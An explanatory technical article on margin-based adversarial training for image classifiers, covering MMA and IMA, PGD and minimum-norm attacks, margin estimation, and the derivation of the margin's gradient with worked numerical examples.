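# Margin-based adversarial training: how MMA and IMA work and how robust their models are

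## Adversarial examples, margins and standard adversarial training

Margin-based adversarial training is a family of methods for making image classifiers harder to fool. An image classifier sorts pictures into a fixed set of classes, and a change too small for a person to notice can make it choose the wrong class. The standard defence is to train the classifier on pictures with such changes, using the same limit on the size of the change for every picture. Margin-based methods estimate each picture's margin, which is how large a change the classifier currently withstands on that picture, and train the classifier to increase it. Two of these methods are max-margin adversarial (MMA) training, which Ding, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *MMA Training* (2018), and increasing-margin adversarial (IMA) training.

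### Classifiers, perturbations and norms

A modern image classifier is a neural network, a function with many adjustable weights θ. It takes an image's pixel values x as input and outputs a score, or logit, for each class. The predicted class is the one with the highest score. Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, usually the cross-entropy, which is small when the true class y scores well above the others. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the true class's score ties with the highest score of any other class.

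An adversarial perturbation is a small change δ to an input x, chosen so that the classifier gets x + δ wrong. Ding and colleagues illustrate it with a picture of a panda that a classifier relabels as a bucket. Most experiments in this field use two collections of small images, MNIST and CIFAR-10. MNIST holds handwritten digits of 28 by 28 grey pixels, and CIFAR-10 holds colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes of animals and vehicles.

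The length of a perturbation is measured with a norm. The l2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. An l-infinity limit of 8/255, the most common choice for CIFAR-10, lets an attacker change every pixel value by up to 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Lengths in the two norms are not comparable. As *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) points out, an l-infinity limit of ε on MNIST allows perturbations with l2 lengths up to 28ε, because 28 is the square root of the number of pixels.

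Suppose an image has two pixels, both with the value 0.5, and a classifier gives class A the score 3x₁ + 4x₂ and class B a constant score of 2.8. Class A scores 3.5, so it leads by 0.7. Darkening both pixels by 0.1 lowers A's score to 1.2 + 1.6 = 2.8, which is a tie, and no smaller change per pixel can produce one. The image is therefore 0.1 from the boundary in the l-infinity norm. In the l2 norm, the smallest change that produces a tie darkens the first pixel by 0.084 and the second by 0.112, so the distance is 0.14. Each distance equals the lead divided by a measure of how steeply the lead changes, which is 3 + 4 = 7 for l-infinity and √(3² + 4²) = 5 for l2. A real image has thousands of pixels, so very small changes to each can add up to a large change in the scores.

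### The margin and the logit margin

The margin of an input is the length of the shortest perturbation that makes the classifier get it wrong:

d(x, y) = min ‖δ‖ such that the classifier gets x + δ wrong

Ding and colleagues call the δ that attains this minimum the "shortest successful perturbation". It leads from x to the nearest point on the decision boundary, called the boundary point. If the classifier already gets x wrong, no perturbation is needed and the margin is zero. Other authors call the margin the "input margin", "robust radius" or "minimum distortion".

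The logit margin differs from the margin. It is the score of the true class minus the highest score of any other class. In the two-pixel example, the logit margin is 0.7, while the margin is 0.1 or 0.14 depending on the norm. Multiplying both scores by ten raises the logit margin to 7 but does not move the boundary, so the margin stays the same. A large logit margin is evidence of a large margin only if the scores cannot change too fast as the input changes. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) relates the logit margin to the margin through the Lipschitz constant, an upper limit on how fast a function's output can change with its input. If the logit margin can change by at most L per unit of distance, the margin is at least the logit margin divided by L.

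In the margin-based models discussed here, the logit margin is a poor substitute for the margin. In *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) estimated the margins of all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images for 19 robustly trained models and compared the ranking of images by margin with their ranking by logit margin. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and around 0 when they are unrelated. Seventeen models scored between 0.68 and 0.82. The MMA model scored lowest, at 0.28, and the other outlier, at 0.43, also came from a method that enlarges margins. For the MMA model, a logit-margin cut-off that catches 95% of the images with margins below 8/255 also flags 83% of the images with larger margins.

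Computing the exact margin is intractable for deep networks. The length of any successful perturbation is an upper bound, since the margin is the length of the shortest one. Certification methods give a lower bound, a radius within which the prediction provably does not change. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), robustness measured by attacks can fail under a stronger attack, whereas certificates are rigorous but often conservative.

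### Projected gradient descent and standard adversarial training

The most widely used attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the basis of both training and testing. For an l-infinity radius ε, it runs as follows:

1. Start from a random point within distance ε of the image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values, which shows for each pixel whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss.
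3. Move every pixel value by a fixed step α in the direction that increases the loss.
4. Project back: where a pixel value now differs from the original by more than ε, reset it to the edge of the permitted range.
5. Repeat from the second step a set number of times.

In the two-pixel example, suppose PGD starts at the image itself, with ε = 0.15 and α = 0.05. Each step darkens both pixels by 0.05. The second step reaches the tie and the third crosses it, after which the projection holds both pixels at 0.35. The resulting perturbation has size 0.15, although 0.1 would have sufficed. PGD searches for the highest loss within a given radius, not the shortest way across the boundary, so a method that needs the margin has to extend it.

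Standard adversarial training puts this attack inside the training loop. It looks for the weights that solve

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where L is the loss. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem and the outer minimum the trainer's. In each training step, PGD approximates the inner maximum for a batch of images, and the trainer then updates the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, justifies taking the gradient at the perturbed images if the loss is smooth and the maximum exact. Neither condition holds for these networks, as Mądry and colleagues acknowledge, but in their experiments the adversarial loss fell steadily all the same. They also restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. From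 this they conjectured that other attacks that use only gradients would not do much better than PGD.

Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 used seven steps of size 2 and a radius of 8, both on the 0 to 255 scale. The network classified 87.3% of unperturbed test images correctly, against 95.2% for a network of the same design with ordinary training. Under attack at radius 8, its accuracy was 56.1% after a single gradient step, 50.0% after seven steps of PGD and 45.8% after twenty. Reports of robust accuracy therefore have to name the attack as well as the radius.

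Zhang, Xing and colleagues introduced TRADES in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019). The method divides the images misclassified under attack into those the classifier gets wrong even without an attack and those it gets right but that lie within ε of the decision boundary. Its loss therefore combines the ordinary loss on the clean image with a weighted penalty on the largest difference between the classifier's outputs for the clean image and for any perturbed version within ε.

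### Robust accuracy and the mean margin

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that a classifier gets right. True robust accuracy at radius ε is the share that it gets right under every perturbation of length up to ε. An input passes that test exactly when its margin exceeds ε. Writing A(ε) for the true robust accuracy,

A(ε) = share of inputs with d(x, y) > ε

and A(0) is the clean accuracy, because misclassified inputs have margin zero. Ngnawé and colleagues checked this relation on real models. They compared the share of correctly classified images with estimated margins above 8/255 with the robust accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The two figures differed by 1.3 percentage points on average for CIFAR-10 models, and by 0.48 for CIFAR-100 models.

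An input with margin d counts towards A at every radius from 0 up to d and at none beyond. It thus adds a strip of length d to the area under the curve of A against ε, and averaging over all inputs gives

mean margin = ∫₀^∞ A(ε) dε

If four test images have margins of 0, 2, 6 and 12, in units of 1/255, clean accuracy is 75% and robust accuracy is 50% at radius 4 and 25% at radius 8. The mean margin is 5, which equals the area under the curve of robust accuracy against radius: 0.75 × 2 + 0.5 × 4 + 0.25 × 6 = 5.

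The average margin equals the area under the robust accuracy curve only if misclassified inputs are given a margin of zero. The equality does not hold under two other conventions. Ngnawé and colleagues define the margin as the distance to the nearest change of prediction, which is positive even where the prediction is wrong. *Does simple trump complex?* (Brooks, Davel and Mouton, 2025) describes a linear approximation that is negative for misclassified inputs.

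A larger mean margin does not guarantee higher robust accuracy at any particular radius. A second classifier with a margin of 5 on all four images has the same mean as the first, but its robust accuracy is 100% at radius 4 and zero at radius 8. The same identity holds for certified radii, which Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2020) set out to maximise in *MACER*, but the average certified radius has turned out to be misleading. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, studied classifiers that vote over many noisy copies of an input. On a balanced two-class problem, with 200 noisy copies per input, a classifier that always gives the same class had an average certified radius of 0.913, compared with 0.909 for one that was right on 90% of the noisy copies of every input. They also found that existing training methods raised the average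 by improving easy inputs while hard ones got worse. This is partly specific to randomized smoothing, where the certified radius rises extremely steeply as the votes approach unanimity. But any method that targets an average margin can raise it by improving easy inputs while hard ones get worse.

### The case against one fixed radius

Standard adversarial training requires choosing the perturbation radius ε in advance, and Ding and colleagues regard the usual choice as arbitrary. A small ε doesn't make the network robust, but a large one reduces its clean accuracy. They trained CIFAR-10 networks with several values of ε and counted an image as robust only if all 320 PGD attacks on it failed. Some of these attacks were computed on the network itself, and the rest were transferred from other networks.

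| Training radius (× 1/255) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 8/255 | Robust accuracy at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 85.14% | 46.47% | 12.33% |
| 16 | 68.86% | 46.09% | 22.73% |
| 24 | 10.90% | 10.34% | 10.00% |
| 24, raised gradually from 0 | 58.36% | 41.13% | 23.76% |

Raising the radius from 8 to 16 lowered clean accuracy by 16 points and raised accuracy against attacks of size 16 by 10 points, but did not improve accuracy against attacks of size 8. At a radius of 24, training failed, with accuracy at 10%, the same as guessing among ten classes. Increasing the radius gradually over the first 50 passes through the data fixed this, so the failure was an optimisation problem and did not prove that the radius was unlearnable.

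Later experiments with other training recipes also found that training with a larger radius lowers clean accuracy. In *SORA* (2026), the clean accuracy of N-FGSM, a fast form of adversarial training, fell from 87.40% to 61.20% as the training radius rose from 4/255 to 16/255. In *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025), switching to a radius of 10/255 partway through training lowered the clean accuracy of one strong method from 82.09% to 77.57%, while its accuracy under AutoAttack rose only from 50.72% to 50.91%. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) did find marginal gains in robustness for standard adversarial training with radii of 1.1 and 1.2 times the usual 8/255.

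The trade-off also depends on the weight on the TRADES penalty. Zhang and colleagues kept the radius fixed and varied only this weight. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell from 91.31% to 81.72% as robust accuracy under PGD rose from 26.53% to 50.64%. On MNIST, the same sweep lowered clean accuracy by a quarter of a point, probably because the task is easier.

The other complaint is that some images are ambiguous or lie close to another class, so a radius that suits a clear picture may be too large for them. *Instance adaptive adversarial training* (2019) was an early response. After a warm-up with one radius for all images, it gives each image its own radius and adjusts it according to whether PGD succeeds at that size. *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness* (2021), a survey, reports that this eases the trade-off but slightly reduces robustness. The survey also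 objects that in many standard datasets, images of different classes lie further apart than the usual ε. Where the gap is more than twice ε, the neighbourhoods of differently labelled images do not overlap, so some classifier could in principle be right on all of them. This weakens the claim that certain images are bound to have small margins. In practice, a single radius may still not suit every image, because the networks that people manage to train have very unequal margins.

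### Average and minimum margins

Maximising a margin is an older idea than adversarial training. A support vector machine (SVM), in its basic form, separates two classes with a flat boundary and places that boundary as far as possible from the nearest training example. The distance in question is the same one, as *RAT* (2025) notes, but the two methods combine the distances differently. Ding and colleagues write the comparison for the case in which the classifier gets every training example right:

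SVM: maximise over θ the smallest d(xᵢ, yᵢ)

MMA: maximise over θ the sum of all d(xᵢ, yᵢ)

If training maximizes the smallest margin, only the closest example matters, and a single mislabelled picture among 50,000 could determine the result. If it maximizes the average margin, an extra unit of margin counts equally for every picture, including those already far from the boundary. MMA limits this with a hinge threshold, d_max, beyond which additional margin no longer counts. The distance to a flat boundary has a simple formula, as in the two-pixel example, but the distance to a deep network's boundary has none. Ding and colleagues note that their method of calculating the gradient of a margin would also work for the SVM-style objective, which maximizes the minimum, but they pursued the average and left the minimum to later work.

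## Estimating how far an input lies from the decision boundary

Margin-based training has to estimate each image's margin and boundary point, and update both estimates as the weights change. It needs the boundary point because the training step acts there.

### Why the exact margin is intractable

Many image classifiers use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A ReLU network divides the space of possible images into a huge number of regions and computes a different linear function in each. The boundary point nearest to an input may lie in any of these regions.

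Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU classifier has a successful perturbation within a given l-infinity radius. A ReLU network can compute any logical formula, so an attack that always found a perturbation when one existed could also solve 3SAT, the problem of finding true and false values that make a logical formula true. No known method solves every 3SAT problem in polynomial time. Knowing the exact margin would answer the question for every radius, so computing it is at least as hard. This is a worst-case result, and trained networks may be easier than the ones in the proof. Exact solvers exist for ReLU networks, but Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, note that they require too much computation for large, normally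 trained ones.

A successful attack gives an upper bound on the margin, since no successful perturbation can be shorter than the margin. If an attack succeeds with a perturbation of length 6/255, the margin is at most 6/255, even if the attack is crude. If another attack succeeds at 4/255, the bound falls to 4/255. An attack that fails at 8/255 doesn't prove that the margin is larger than 8/255, because a better attack might succeed at that size.

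The bound can be tight. Marro and Lombardi computed exact distances for small MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks and found that a pool of seven attacks overestimated them by only 2.04% to 4.65% on average. But training requires margin estimates for tens of thousands of images in every pass through the data, which usually leaves time for only one short attack per image.

### The first-order formula

The cheapest estimate treats the network as linear around the image. Let f_y be the score of the true class and f_j the score of a rival class. For a small perturbation δ, the gap between them is approximately

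f_y(x) − f_j(x) + g·δ, where g = ∇f_y(x) − ∇f_j(x)

The gradients here are with respect to the pixel values. A successful perturbation has to bring the gap down to zero. By Hölder's inequality, a perturbation of length ‖δ‖ in the l_p norm can change the gap by at most ‖δ‖ times the l_q norm of g, where 1/p + 1/q = 1, and some perturbation achieves exactly that. The shortest one that closes the gap therefore has length

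d ≈ (f_y(x) − f_j(x)) / ‖∇f_y(x) − ∇f_j(x)‖_q

The l_q norm is the dual of the l_p norm. The l2 norm is its own dual, and the dual of l-infinity is l1, the sum of the absolute values. With several rival classes, the formula gives one distance per class, and the estimate is the smallest of them. Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018) built a training loss on this formula in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification*.

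The formula is exact for a linear classifier. In the two-pixel image from the previous section, both pixels are 0.5, class A scores 3x₁ + 4x₂, and class B always scores 2.8. If we add a class C that scores 9x₁ − 4x₂, the scores for A, B and C are 3.5, 2.8 and 2.5.

- For B, the gap is 0.7 and the l2 norm of the gradient difference is 5, which gives 0.14 as before.
- For C, the gap is 1.0 and the gradient difference is (−6, 8), with l2 norm 10. The distance is 1.0/10 = 0.1.

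The margin is 0.1, and the nearest boundary point is (0.56, 0.42), where A and C both score 3.36. The boundary with C is closer than the boundary with B, even though B scores higher than C at the input. An estimator that saves time by checking only the highest-scoring class other than A would check B and return 0.14.

The formula can be badly wrong on a curved function. For example, suppose an image has a single pixel at 0.5, and darkening it by t changes the logit margin to 1 − t − 90t². At t = 0 the logit margin is 1 and falls at a rate of 1, so the formula gives a distance of 1. The pixel can't move that far, since darkening it by 0.5 makes it black. The boundary is at t = 0.1, where 1 − 0.1 − 0.9 = 0. The estimate is ten times too large because the logit margin falls much more slowly at the image than it does further out.

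The estimate can also be too small. Suppose the logit margin falls steadily from 1 to 0.1 over the first 0.1 of darkening, then takes another 0.1 to reach zero, and brightening never lowers it. The slope at the image is 9, so the estimated distance to the boundary is 0.11, but the true distance is 0.2. The first-order estimate is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound. For a ReLU network, it is guaranteed to be exact only if the linear region around the image contains every perturbation up to the estimated length.

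The formula is fast to compute because it needs gradients at only one point. Elsayed and colleagues checked all nine rival classes on MNIST and CIFAR-10 but only one on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes. Training took 20% to 60% longer than with cross-entropy, far less extra time than an attack with many steps would add.

### AN-PGD and BPGD

PGD doesn't look for the shortest perturbation, so MMA and IMA use it only as a first step and then search for the boundary.

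MMA uses Adaptive Norm PGD (AN-PGD). For each image, the algorithm stores the length it found in the previous pass through the data. Ding and colleagues then proceed as follows:

1. Run PGD with the stored length as its radius, for 10 steps on CIFAR-10 or 40 on MNIST.
2. Keep the direction of the resulting perturbation and vary only its length.
3. If the classifier still gets the perturbed image right, search outwards, from the current length up to 1.05 times the hinge threshold d_max. If it gets the image wrong, search inwards, between the current length and zero.
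4. Halve the search interval ten times, each time keeping the half that contains the crossing.

Ten halvings shrink the interval by a factor of 1,024, so with a hinge threshold of 32/255, the length is uncertain by at most about 0.03/255. Nearly all the error in the estimated margin therefore comes from the direction. If the boundary is flat and the direction is off by an angle θ, the l2 length is the margin divided by cos θ, which is twice the margin at 60 degrees.

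The stored radius affects the direction in which PGD moves the image. In the three-class example, let the loss be the highest rival score minus A's score. Within an l2 radius of 0.05, the loss is highest towards B, so even a perfect PGD would move that way and the outward search would return 0.14. Within a radius of 0.08, the loss is highest towards C, so with a perfect PGD the search would return the true margin of 0.1. Real PGD could still miss C at that radius, because the gradient at the image points towards B.

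AN-PGD also searches for a slightly different boundary, where the true class's probability falls to one half. Ding and colleagues use this boundary because it gives a smoother loss. With more than two classes, the true class can still be the most probable class there. The distance to this boundary is never greater than the margin, so AN-PGD's result is strictly an upper bound on that distance, not on the margin.

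*Increasing-Margin Adversarial (IMA) Training to Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks* (2020) describes IMA's estimator, BPGD. BPGD also starts with PGD at a stored radius, using 20 steps, but it classifies the image after every step. It looks for two successive images where the classifier gets the first right and the second wrong, then searches the straight segment between them, again with ten halvings.

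Suppose PGD attacks the two-pixel image with only classes A and B, an l-infinity radius of 0.15 and steps of 0.04. After each step, it has darkened both pixels by a total of 0.04, 0.08, 0.12 and then 0.15. BPGD searches between 0.08 and 0.12, AN-PGD searches between 0 and 0.15, and both find the boundary at 0.1. The two methods give different answers when PGD's path bends, because AN-PGD searches the straight line from the image through PGD's last point, whereas BPGD finds where the path crossed the boundary. Neither point is necessarily the nearest one on the boundary.

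### DDN and FAB

Minimum-norm attacks try to shorten the perturbation throughout the search. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Rony, Hafemann and colleagues, 2018) introduced one for the l2 norm, called DDN. At each step, DDN moves the perturbed image in the direction that raises the loss, then sets the perturbation's length separately. The length shrinks by 5% if the classifier already got the image wrong and grows by 5% otherwise. The attack crosses the boundary repeatedly while the direction keeps improving, and it returns the shortest successful perturbation it found.

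The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB) of Croce and Hein applies the first-order formula repeatedly. DeepFool, an earlier attack, does this too but stops at the first point the classifier gets wrong. In the one-pixel example, the formula's first step is 1, which the limit on pixel values cuts to 0.5. The classifier gets that black pixel wrong, so DeepFool stops and returns 0.5, five times the true margin. Recomputing the formula at each new point would have given 0.258, then 0.147, 0.107 and 0.100.

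FAB keeps going in this way and adds steps that hold the search close to the original image. Each iteration works as follows:

1. Approximate the network as linear at the current point, and find the rival class whose approximate boundary is nearest.
2. Find the points on that boundary nearest to the current point and to the original image, within the permitted pixel values. Move to a weighted average of the two, overshooting slightly to get across the real boundary.
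3. If the classifier gets the new point wrong, record it if it is the closest so far, then move 10% of the way back towards the original image.

After the last iteration, three interpolation steps refine the closest point. FAB works for the l1, l2 and l-infinity norms.

Rony and colleagues compared DeepFool and DDN with the Carlini–Wagner attack on the adversarially trained networks of Mądry and colleagues. Carlini–Wagner is a slow method that minimises a weighted sum of the perturbation's length and a misclassification term, and it has to search for the right weight. The table gives the mean l2 length of the successful perturbations.

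| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 4.96 | 1.49 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 2.08 | 0.69 |
| DDN, 1,000 steps | 1.84 | 0.67 |
| Shortest of the three for each image | 1.69 | 0.66 |

On MNIST, DeepFool's mean distance is nearly three times that of the three attacks combined, even though it excludes the 8.4% of images for which DeepFool found no adversarial example. At an l2 radius of 1.5, the MNIST network's robust accuracy is 93.1% against DeepFool alone but 67.3% against all three attacks. DeepFool did much better on the normally trained CIFAR-10 network that Rony and colleagues used to compare attacks, where its mean was 0.18 and DDN's was 0.15. An estimator that works at the start of training may therefore become unreliable as the network becomes more robust.

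PGD can fail completely on some networks. Croce and Hein tested a CIFAR-10 network with very large scores, which make the gradient of the cross-entropy loss vanish numerically. Its robust accuracy under PGD was 90.2% at 8/255. Dividing the scores by a million, which doesn't move the boundary, reduced this to 12.9%, and a larger step size reduced it to 2.5%. FAB reached 0.3% without any adjustment, because a constant factor in the scores cancels out in its first-order formula. AN-PGD should avoid this problem, since the gradient of its loss doesn't vanish when the true class is far ahead.

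FAB isn't always the strongest attack. Across 30 combinations of model and l-infinity radius on MNIST and CIFAR-10, it gave the lowest average robust accuracy, 45.47% compared with 46.07% for PGD. But in one case, robust accuracy was 17.1 percentage points higher under FAB than under the best attack. On a subset of ImageNet, PGD was slightly stronger on average for the l2 and l-infinity norms.

### Costs and failed searches

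Computing gradients takes up most of an estimator's time. The halving steps of AN-PGD and BPGD use only the network's output, which takes less time to compute. The table compares the number of gradient steps per image and what happens in training when a search fails.

| Estimator | Gradient steps per image | If the search finds no successful perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| First-order formula | 1 | Does not arise, as the formula involves no search |
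| AN-PGD | 10 on CIFAR-10, 40 on MNIST | MMA treats the margin as very large and does not try to increase it |
| BPGD | 20 | IMA trains only on the clean image and raises the stored radius by a fixed amount |
| DDN | 100 | DDN training uses the clean image instead |
| FAB | 1 per iteration, covering the scores of all classes | FAB returns no boundary point |

AN-PGD searches outward to just above the hinge threshold, so if the search fails, the margin counts as large enough already. BPGD searches only within its stored radius, so it will often fail early in training, when that radius is small. The radius then grows, making the search more likely to succeed in the next pass.

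Both rules are sensible if the margin is larger than the search range. But the search can also fail because PGD missed a perturbation that exists. MMA then stops working on an image that may be close to the boundary, and IMA increases a radius that may already be too large.

### When the boundary point is too far away

A search can also succeed but return a boundary point that isn't the nearest one. In the three-class example, suppose it returns the point on B's boundary, at 0.14. A training step that lowers B's score there moves B's boundary away, but C's boundary stays at 0.1, so the margin doesn't grow. If the hinge threshold were 0.12, MMA would skip the image because 0.14 is above the threshold, even though the true margin of 0.1 is below it.

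A point beyond the boundary causes a different problem, because raising the logit margin there may not move the boundary farther from the input. Ding and colleagues illustrate this with a one-dimensional sketch. In the one-pixel example, DeepFool returns t = 0.5, where the logit margin is −22. Suppose a training step raises it to −20 there. If the new logit margin function is 1 − t − 82t², the boundary moves out from 0.1 to 0.104. If it is 1 − 4t − 76t², the boundary moves in to 0.091.

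Ding and colleagues found that training only on their margin loss made the loss very flat around the images, which made it harder for PGD to find good perturbations. Under direct attack, one such CIFAR-10 network had a robust accuracy of 53.70% at 8/255. Adding perturbations computed on other networks reduced this to 46.31%, so the direct attacks had missed perturbations for about 7% of the images. Training with an extra loss on clean images made the loss surface steeper and narrowed the difference to about 3 percentage points.

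*Increasing-Margin Adversarial (IMA) Training to Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks* reports that MMA "significantly overestimated" margins on a set of lung scans. About a sixth of MMA's estimates for the training images were above 30 in the l2 norm, yet its accuracy on test images under attacks of that size was zero. A weak search for the decision boundary could explain this gap, but so could the network having larger margins on its training images than on new ones. The paper attributes the overestimation to the way MMA balances the margins of different classes.

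More accurate estimates do not necessarily produce a more robust network. When Brooks and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with a margin loss, replacing the first-order formula with FAB lowered the best robust accuracy under an improved version of PGD from 14.29% to 5.40% and required much more computation. This is weak evidence against accurate estimates, since both networks scored zero under AutoAttack and FAB searched only towards the highest-scoring rival class. The only network that did well under AutoAttack, with 33.24%, used DyART, which combines FAB with a more accurate calculation of how the margin changes with the weights. Brooks and colleagues suspect that this calculation explains DyART's better result.

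## How changing a network's weights enlarges a margin

After a search finds an image's boundary point, the training step must change the weights so that the boundary moves away from the image. Ding and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, ordinary gradient descent on the loss does this if the trainer computes the loss at the boundary point rather than at the image. This result, their Proposition 2.1, is the basis of MMA.

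### The gradient of the margin

Let L(δ, θ) be minus the logit margin at x + δ for a network with weights θ. L is negative where the classifier is right, positive where it is wrong and zero on the boundary. The margin d is the solution of

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to L(δ, θ) = 0

and δ* is the perturbation that attains it. When the weights change, the boundary moves and δ* moves with it. The gradient of d with respect to θ shows how much a small change in each weight would lengthen δ*.

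Danskin's theorem, which justifies the training step in standard adversarial training, does not give this gradient directly. It covers problems in which the weights affect the quantity to be maximised but not the set of permitted perturbations. Standard adversarial training has this form, because the loss depends on the weights while the permitted set is always the same ball of radius ε. In the margin problem, the length ‖δ‖ does not depend on the weights, but the set of perturbations that reach the boundary does. The derivation therefore takes a different route:

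1. At the nearest boundary point, no small move along the boundary shortens the perturbation. The gradients of the length and of the loss with respect to δ must then lie along the same line, so ∇_δ‖δ*‖ + λ∇_δL(δ*, θ) = 0 for some number λ, the Lagrange multiplier.
2. This condition and L(δ*, θ) = 0 form a system of equations for δ* and λ. By the implicit function theorem, the solution changes smoothly with the weights if the length and the loss have continuous second derivatives near δ* and a certain matrix of their derivatives has full rank.
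3. L stays at zero as δ* follows the moving boundary, so the effects of the changing perturbation and the changing weights cancel: ∇_δL · dδ*/dθ + ∂L/∂θ = 0.
4. By the chain rule, the gradient of the margin is ∇_δ‖δ*‖ · dδ*/dθ. Step 1 turns this into −λ∇_δL · dδ*/dθ, and step 3 turns that into λ ∂L/∂θ.

The result is

∇_θ d = λ ∂L(δ*, θ)/∂θ

Since λ is a single number, the gradient of the margin is parallel to the gradient of the loss at the boundary point. The trainer can therefore treat the boundary point as a fixed input, without differentiating through the search that found it.

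The sign of λ determines whether training should lower or raise the loss there. Moving outwards along δ* lengthens the perturbation and takes the classifier from right to wrong, so both ‖δ‖ and L increase. Their gradients point the same way and can cancel only if λ is negative. Taking the inner product of the condition in step 1 with ∇_δL gives

λ = −⟨∇_δ‖δ*‖, ∇_δL⟩ / ‖∇_δL‖₂²

Ding and colleagues derive λ ∂L/∂θ correctly, but the formula they print for the scalar omits the minus sign. This implies that the margin grows when the loss at the boundary point rises. The error doesn't affect MMA, which lowers that loss, but a program that used the printed formula to increase margins would shrink them.

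For the l2 norm, λ is −1/‖∇_δL‖₂. If a training step gives the true class a small lead at the old boundary point, the boundary moves out by that lead divided by the slope of the logit margin, as in the first-order distance formula.

### A worked example

Suppose a linear classifier computes the score w·x + b and classifies the input x = (2, 1) correctly when the score is positive. If w = (3, 4) and b = 0, the score is 10 and the length of w is 5, so the l2 margin is 10/5 = 2. The nearest boundary point is (0.8, −0.6), where the score is 2.4 − 2.4 = 0.

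L is minus the score. Its gradient with respect to w at the boundary point is (−0.8, 0.6), and its slope with respect to the input is 5, so λ = −0.2. The gradient of the margin in w is therefore

−0.2 × (−0.8, 0.6) = (0.16, −0.12)

Differentiating the exact margin, (w·x + b)/‖w‖, gives the same answer: (2, 1)/5 − 10 × (3, 4)/125 = (0.16, −0.12). Adding this vector to w gives (3.16, 3.88) and raises the margin to 2.04. Subtracting it, as one would when following the formula without the minus sign, lowers the margin to 1.96.

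The gradient is at right angles to w. Lengthening w raises the score at x without moving the boundary, so the step that increases the margin fastest doesn't lengthen w. Gradient descent on the same loss at x itself would move w in the direction (2, 1), which partly lengthens it. This would also increase the margin, but less than half as much for the same size of change in w.

### The l-infinity norm and ReLU networks

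Proposition 2.1 requires a smooth norm and a smooth network, and most experiments use neither. The l-infinity norm is not smooth where several pixels tie for the largest change. Such ties are normal. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023) proved in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* that at a nearest boundary point in this norm, every pixel that still affects the logit margin has changed by the maximum amount.

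They derived the gradient in a way that also covers l-infinity. Writing φ for the logit margin and x̂ for the boundary point,

∇_θ d = ∇_θφ(x̂, θ) / ‖∇_xφ(x̂, θ)‖_q

where the l_q norm is the dual of the norm that measures the margin. Since φ is −L, this agrees with the corrected sign. In the two-pixel image from the first section, where class A leads by 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 2.8, the l-infinity boundary point is (0.4, 0.4) and the l1 norm of the slope is 7. The gradient of the margin in the weights (3, 4) is thus (0.4, 0.4)/7, or about (0.057, 0.057). Raising either weight moves the boundary away.

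The loss of a ReLU network is smooth inside each linear region but has kinks where regions meet. If the boundary point lies inside a region, the derivation can still work. But the boundary may have a corner that points towards the image. The nearest point is then the corner, where the second derivatives do not exist.

Proposition 2.2 of Ding and colleagues covers such cases using directional derivatives, which measure the rate of change in a single direction and exist at kinks. If the boundary point is unique, changing the weights in some direction lowers the loss at that point, which increases the margin. This result is weaker than Proposition 2.1 because it doesn't give a formula for the gradient or for how fast the margin grows. But it supports the same training rule, which is to find the boundary point and lower the loss there.

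### Conditions on the boundary point and the step

Both propositions assume that only one boundary point is nearest to the image. Suppose instead that an image has one pixel, with a value of 0.5, and the classifier is right whenever that value is between 0.4 and 0.6. The two boundary points are then equally near, each 0.1 away. A training step could lower the loss at 0.4 by shifting the range to 0.39–0.59. The lower boundary point would then be 0.11 away but the upper one only 0.09, so the margin would shrink from 0.1 to 0.09.

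Standard adversarial training has the same problem. Mądry and colleagues derived a corollary of Danskin's theorem that says a step that lowers the loss at one worst-case perturbation also lowers the worst-case loss. In *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training*, Latorre and colleagues (2023) gave a counterexample to this corollary, in which the worst-case loss rises whatever the learning rate. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024), which adapts Latorre and colleagues' method to language models, explains that when several perturbations tie for the highest loss, the best direction depends on all of them.

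Exact ties may be rare, but near-ties matter because training steps have a finite size. In the three-class example from the previous section, the boundary with class C is 0.1 from the image and the boundary with class B is 0.14 away. A step that pushes C's boundary out to 0.2 without moving B's increases the margin only to 0.14, because B's boundary is then the nearest. A gradient computed at the old boundary point contains no information about B's boundary.

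Some evidence suggests that worst-case perturbations do shift in this way. In *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020) moved the weights of trained CIFAR-10 networks by small amounts in opposite directions and compared the perturbations that PGD found. The perturbations were nearly the same when the weights moved along a random direction, but much less similar when they moved along the direction in which the loss curved most. PGD was searching for the highest loss within a fixed radius, so this is only indirect evidence about nearest boundary points.

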